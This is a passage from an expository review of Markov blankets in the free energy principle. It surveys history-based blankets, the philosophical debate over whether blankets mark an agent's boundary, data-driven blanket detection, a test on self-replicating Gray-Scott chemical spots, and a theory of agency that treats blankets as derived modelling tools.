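The alternative is to condition on the blanket's whole history. Virgo and colleagues explain why this works by drawing a separate node for each variable at each time step, with arrows running only forwards. The present internal and external states then share ancestors among earlier internal and external states. The full sensory and active history blocks every route from these ancestors, but the present sensory and active states alone do not. The initial states may still be correlated, though this correlation fades in a system whose starting point eventually stops affecting it. In the phone-number example, the history includes the moment of reading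 the number, which accounts for both the memory and the paper. Virgo and colleagues expect a similar result in continuous time, and think that a free energy principle built on this condition could apply almost as widely as its proponents originally intended. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* tested single instants, but also allows that a blanket may more naturally concern history.

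Two constructions already use history. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) start with two interacting processes, such as an agent and its environment, observed at discrete time steps. They group all past trajectories of the agent that lead to the same predictions about the environment's next step, given the environment's own past. Each group is one value of the active variable. Grouping the environment's past trajectories in the same way, by what they predict about the agent, gives the sensory variable, and the two variables together form the causal blanket. For example, if a stove affects a thermometer only through its present heat output, that output is the active variable. If the heat takes ten minutes to arrive, the active variable is the stove's output ten minutes earlier.

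Rosas and colleagues prove that every pair of processes has a causal blanket and that it is unique up to relabelling. They do not assume a steady state, and their framework allows old memories that no present sensation causes and that cause no present action. Given the blanket, the whole trajectories of agent and environment are independent if, at each step, their next states are independent given the past of both. Otherwise some dependence between the trajectories remains, and they suggest that such a system may be a poor candidate for a division into agent and environment. They do not yet connect causal blankets to inference.

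The second construction comes partly from Parr. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) applies the blanket to paths and drops the assumption of a steady state. It describes a smooth path by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on, as in a Taylor series. The surprise of a path depends on how large the random jolts would have to be to produce it. If the jolts to different variables are independent, this surprise is a sum with one part for each group of variables. If also no variable's regular push depends on both internal and external states, no part of the sum contains both, so the internal and external paths are independent given the blanket's path.

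This condition is stricter than a ban on direct influence, because it also applies to the blanket's own motion. The three-variable system violates it because the internal and external variables influence each other directly whenever there is solenoidal flow, and both influence the blanket with or without that flow. The example that Parr and his co-authors used to explain memory has a blanket at steady state but not over paths. To satisfy the condition, it would need at least two blanket variables, one sensory and one active, but the 2021 paper says the example is too small to include that division.

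In the path version, the synchronisation map takes the most likely internal path to a belief about external paths. That belief can depend on something that reached the senses long ago, so it can be about a chair that is now out of sight. Friston and colleagues still have to assume that the map exists, and their description of paths is exact only for linear systems, though it is accurate over short times for nonlinear ones.

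Ramstead, another author of the 2021 paper, has since moved closer to the critics. He co-authored *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, which calls blankets in the stationary distribution "rarely realized".

Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2026), in *The active construction of past episodes*, model memory without starting from the statistics of a blanket. They simulate a walker at a fork where one path leads home and the other is flooded. The walker goes back to check a signpost and then takes the path home. Asked later about the first move, it answers that it returned to the signpost because it was unsure of the way. A slowly changing level of the model stores a compressed record of the walk. During the conversation, the model treats visual input as uninformative, much as a person might close their eyes to remember, and a faster level replays the walk. Parr and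 his colleagues then damage the model in four ways, so that it fails to encode the episode, retain it, retrieve it or suppress current visual input.

This is memory in the ordinary sense. The walker still has information about which path leads home when the signpost is out of sight, and the direction home has not changed. Unlike a blanket defined by the steady state, one defined over histories allows for this.

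## Can a Markov blanket show where an agent ends?

Pearl's rule gives a blanket for any set of variables already labelled internal, and in the three-variable example the equations work equally well if inside and outside are swapped. This doesn't matter in statistics, but it is a difficulty for anyone who wants a blanket to show where an agent ends. Bruineberg and colleagues developed this difficulty into a general argument in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, which the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with 35 commentaries. They thank Parr, among others, for comments on earlier versions.

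### Two meanings and a dilemma

According to Bruineberg and colleagues, the literature on the free energy principle uses "Markov blanket" to mean two things. A Pearl blanket is a property of a statistical model, and it determines which variables can be ignored when estimating another. A Friston blanket is a boundary in the world, such as the surface of a cell, which separates a system from its surroundings whether or not anyone models it. In their view, Markov blankets began as devices for the modeller, like the contour lines on a map, and from about 2012 researchers increasingly treated them as real features of the world, like the rivers on a map.

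The two blankets belong to different research programmes. In one, "inference with a model", an organism or a scientist uses a model to estimate something hidden, and a blanket at most simplifies the calculation. Bruineberg and colleagues do not object to this, and one of their examples is Parr's own work on eye movements, which does not depend on where the person ends. Parr, Mirza and colleagues (2019) recorded eye movements together with the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. They compared several models that the brain might use to direct the gaze, and chose the one that best predicted both kinds of data after a penalty for complexity.

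In "inference within a model", the scientist represents an agent and its environment as one network and uses the network to identify the boundary between them. Friston's simulated soup is the standard example, and the claim by Ramstead and colleagues that their boundaries are ontological is another.

Pearl blankets are mathematically sound, but they belong to a model, and a fact about a model does not settle where an organism or a mind ends. Friston blankets could settle it, but only if we also assume that conditional independence in the right model marks a real boundary, which the mathematics does not establish. Bruineberg and colleagues say that nobody has yet argued for this assumption, though they do not claim to have refuted it.

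They consider three ways to connect the network to the world. A literalist holds that the world is itself a network of blankets within blankets, which is a metaphysical assumption rather than a result. A realist holds that the network represents the world, and then needs a reason to prefer one network to another. An instrumentalist treats the network as a useful description, which is safe but gives up the claim about what exists. Colombo (2022), in *Nothing but a useful tool?*, points out that even the instrumentalist has to show that these models are useful, because it is unclear whether they make new predictions or help anyone to intervene in the world.

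Some realists count a Markov blanket as an agent's boundary only if the system inside it minimises free energy. This requirement excludes too little, because researchers have described the Earth's climate in these terms, as well as the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. Parr has also applied blankets to enzyme reactions.

### The doctor's hammer

Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer stretches a tendon, a signal reaches motor neurons in the spinal cord, and these contract the thigh muscle so that the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose. In a simple network of these causes, the hammer and the motor command from the patient's brain are both parents of the spinal neurons. The hammer's parent is the doctor's intention, and the command's parent is the patient's intention. The spinal neurons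 cause the leg to move, but another person might also move it by kicking it.

Suppose that the motor command is internal. Pearl's rule then puts its parent (the patient's intention), its child (the spinal neurons) and its child's other parent (the hammer) in the blanket. This makes the hammer part of the patient's boundary, as a "sensory state". Excluding the hammer would mean no longer using conditional independence to draw the boundary, because the command and the hammer are not independent given the neurons alone. If the spinal neurons have fired, learning that the hammer struck makes a deliberate command less likely.

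Starting from the spinal neurons gives a different blanket, with a boundary made up of the hammer, the patient's own motor command, the leg's movement and the other person's kick.

Adding detail to the network doesn't settle where the patient ends. The network leaves out the tendon and the sensory nerve, through which the hammer acts on the spinal neurons. If we add these steps, the nerve signal replaces the hammer in the blanket of the motor command, and the hammer falls outside the patient, as it should. But we can keep adding steps. Bruineberg and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Anderson, who argues that there is always a cause still closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. If we add those chemicals, the nerve signal falls outside as well. Each added step moves the boundary inward, and we would stop at the skin only if we already knew where it was.

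The appropriate level of detail depends on the data and the purpose of the model. Statistical model selection favours the simplest model that explains the observations, and a brain scan that combines signals from many neurons cannot support a model of single neurons. Similar choices shaped the soup simulation. Friston's table of which particles influenced which recorded only chemical influence, although the particles also exerted mechanical forces on each other. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a different table. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones, which is unsurprising because all the forces were short-range.

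Facchin (2022), in *There is no "inference within a model"*, argues that using a Markov blanket to find an agent's boundary is circular, because one must choose the internal variable before using Pearl's rule to find its blanket. Facchin also considers the dispute over whether minds extend beyond the brain. If whatever lies inside the blanket counts as internal, and the blanket encloses everything that makes up the mind, then the mind is internal by definition. But the dispute depends partly on facts, such as whether a device outside the body could perform the same function as a brain process.

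### Can a realist answer?

In *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, Friston (2022) replies that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same thing applied to two kinds of network, those without time and those that unfold in time. For example, the present is a Markov blanket between the past and the future. He confirms that the free energy principle uses blankets to model the real boundaries of living systems, but adds that no blanket is privileged. A system can be divided in many ways at one scale, and no scale is special. He denies that this makes the divisions arbitrary.

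That may be a fair answer to the charge of using one word for two things, but it amounts to conceding the point about agents. If the principle does not favour one blanket over another, we cannot use it to decide whether the patient ends at the skin, the spinal cord or the hammer. Friston also names two probability distributions that might have a blanket, the steady-state density and the distribution over paths. The three-variable system has a blanket in the first but not the second, so the choice of distribution can change the answer.

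Kiefer and Hohwy (2022), in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, object to the comparison with maps. Contour lines represent something real, and a walker who crosses them expects to feel the slope. Kiefer and Hohwy hold that a successful theory resembles its subject in structure, so it is not a fallacy to attribute a good model's structure to the world. A system may contain many patterns of conditional independence, all of them real.

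They are right about contour lines, but the fact that the ground has a real height doesn't make the 200-metre line the edge of the hill. Someone chose to draw a line at that height. Kiefer and Hohwy seem content with this. They value the free energy principle for its account of how systems maintain their boundaries, and write that we can distinguish organisms from their environments "well enough without it".

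In *Scientific realism about Friston blankets without literalism*, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff (2022) make the stronger claim that a blanket could represent a real boundary even if the organism does not literally have a blanket. They accuse Bruineberg and colleagues of assuming that it couldn't. Scientists routinely use idealised models that are only approximately true, and a blanket could be such a model of the processes by which a living thing produces and maintains its boundary. An interest in those processes would guide the modeller's choices, so they would not be arbitrary. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff also deny that the modeller must know the boundary beforehand, since the boundary is what is in question in disputes over whether a notebook or another tool is part of someone's mind.

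However, Bruineberg and colleagues separate realism from literalism, and their objection to realism is about how to choose among models. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff use self-production to make that choice. That criterion is reasonable, but a biologist could apply it without testing for conditional independence, and a Markov blanket adds no further reason to draw the boundary in the same place.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, doubt that the two kinds of blanket are sharply distinct. A scientist can start by using a blanket as a mere tool and gradually add details specific to the boundary being studied, such as how a cell builds its own membrane. The model then becomes a more specific account of causes, and the blanket helps to specify the parts of the model that concern boundaries. Seth and colleagues apply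 the same idea to the difference between being a model and having one. An observer can describe a Watt governor as being a model of its surroundings. Saying that a brain has a model is a stronger claim, which is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions.

This is a good description of how modelling proceeds. But on this view, too, a cell's membrane and the movable beam between two pendulums can both be Markov blankets, so it takes the added features to distinguish them.

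Bruineberg and colleagues called their response to the commentaries *The Emperor Is Naked*, which hardly suggests a retreat.

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) take a harsher view in an article on what they call the "Markov blanket trick". They object that a researcher can impose a blanket on a system after the fact and then redescribe whatever the system does as inference. If this works for any dynamics, no observation could count against it. The objection applies to loose uses of the term, in which anything with a lasting boundary has a blanket, but conditional independence is a definite claim that can turn out to be false.

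### Searching for blankets in data

Researchers who use the free energy principle usually assume a blanket and attach it to fixed components. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), Beck and Ramstead aim to detect blankets from observations, including blankets that move. Allowing blankets to move matters for living things, which constantly replace their material, and for flames, which Friston said in 2013 have no blanket.

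Their algorithm receives measurements of many small elements over time, such as the positions of particles. It assumes that at each moment every element belongs to the environment, a boundary or an interior, and that a few hidden variables summarise what the elements in each role are doing. The environment and the interior can interact only through the boundary. Neither the role labels nor the laws of motion are given, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and hidden variables from the current version of the laws and estimating the laws from the current labels. Each round lowers a variational free energy, which here belongs to the scientist's inference, not to the object under study. The method also penalises complexity, so it favours divisions under which the whole system follows simple laws.

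Because the labels can change, an object can move through material that stays still. For example, a piece of fuse cord can change labels as the flame passes. Beck and Ramstead report that the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell, the Lorenz attractor and Newton's cradle (the desk toy with a row of hanging balls).

These are simple demonstrations, and the authors want the divisions to agree largely with human intuition, so intuition still helps to decide which boundaries are correct. They also infer independence from the absence of direct influence between interior and environment, which is not enough if both can affect the same boundary variable, as their equations allow.

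Even a perfect detector of this kind would find objects in general, not just agents. Newton's cradle, for example, has no interests, and Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems". They define an object's type by the behaviour of its blanket. For an agent, that behaviour would include its policy, the rule that leads from observations to actions. But their equations are symmetric, so it also includes the "policy" of the environment.

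### A test on chemical spots

In 1993 John E. Pearson showed that a simulated chemical reaction, the Gray–Scott model, produces spots that grow, stretch and divide. One substance feeds the reaction and the other, the activator, makes more of itself. When crowded, the spots compete for the first substance and some of them die. In October 2026 Pearson used these spots to test the blanket condition in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?*

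The simulation ran on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and spots had a radius of about 21 pixels. Pearson took the average concentration of the activator in a spot's core as its internal state, and the average in a ring 24 pixels wide just outside the spot as its external state. The main candidate for the blanket was the flux, the net amount of each substance diffusing across the boundary. The 500 snapshots yielded 96,315 observations of individual spots.

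Pearson measured dependence by conditional mutual information, which is zero if and only if two variables are independent given a third. Inside and outside shared 0.075 nats without conditioning. Conditioning on the flux raised this by 73 per cent, to 0.130 nats, while conditioning on the concentrations at the boundary itself lowered it by only about a fifth, to 0.061 nats. The choice of measure matters, because a cruder test that detects only straight-line relationships had suggested that flux removes about 38 per cent of the shared variance.

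Conditioning on the flux makes the inside and outside more dependent because the flux is a common effect of both. Substances diffuse from high concentration to low, so the flux depends on the difference between the two concentrations. Suppose the concentrations were unrelated, but someone knew that the inside was 2 units higher than the outside. Learning that the inside was at 5 would then reveal that the outside was at 3. Statisticians call such a common effect a collider, and the car that would not start is another example. Conditioning on a quantity at the boundary may therefore fail to make the two sides independent, even if that quantity carries everything that crosses.

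Pearson next conditioned on a band of the surrounding field as well as the flux, and measured the dependence between the spot's interior and a ring beyond the band. As a control, he did the same for disks of equal size where there was no spot. The results are in nats, and values below zero are noise in the estimate.

| Width of band | No band, flux only | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
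| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty regions | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

A band about one radius thick screens the spot almost completely. This supports Friston's argument that short-range forces create blankets. But an empty region needs only a thinner band, so having a blanket doesn't distinguish a spot from the gap between spots. The only result specific to the spots is that their dependence reaches about 8 pixels further.

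Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, treating the outside as the hidden cause, the flux as the observation and the interior as the source of the belief. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might hope to see in a living thing. A simple measure of how far a spot's profile departs from the average profile followed nearly the same curve, with a correlation of 0.934. The chemical equations contain no beliefs, and the spots had already failed the blanket test with flux. This supports the worry of Raja and colleagues, since a free energy can rise and fall as expected in a system that shows no other sign of inference.

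The study uses two averages in place of the full interior and exterior. Averaging can only lose shared information, so the dependence Pearson found should also exist in the full description, provided that the way the spots were outlined did not create it. But another choice of blanket variables might screen off the interior from the exterior better, and Pearson does not claim that no blanket exists. The simulation is also deterministic, whereas Friston's theory assumes random fluctuations. The study covers only one setting of one model, and it tests the blanket at single instants instead of over histories.

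### Agency without a blanket to ground it

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) start their theory of agency from what an organism does to stay in existence and introduce blankets later. They note that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have a steady-state description, but that this description alone is not enough to tell which of them produce their own boundaries. A flame, a thermostat and a cell all persist, but a thermostat's goal comes from whoever set it.

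They separate four properties that researchers often conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that constrain its own processes, as a cell rebuilds its enzymes and membrane while matter flows through it. It is goal-directed if it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive. It is an agent if its own organisation also lets it anticipate possible futures and adjust how it interacts with its environment accordingly. It is open-ended if it can remake the variables and norms its future survival depends on. Time is essential to the scheme because the structures act, decay and get rebuilt at different speeds.

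López-Díaz and Gershenson call their signs of these properties provisional, and biologists still have to show that the signs can be measured reliably. But a cell has these properties and a candle doesn't. Markov blankets and active inference remain in the theory as "derived modeling tools". Once biologists have established that a cell maintains its membrane and acts in anticipation of what may happen next, they can use a blanket to describe the exchange across that membrane. The evidence that the cell is an agent and ends at its membrane comes from those earlier findings.
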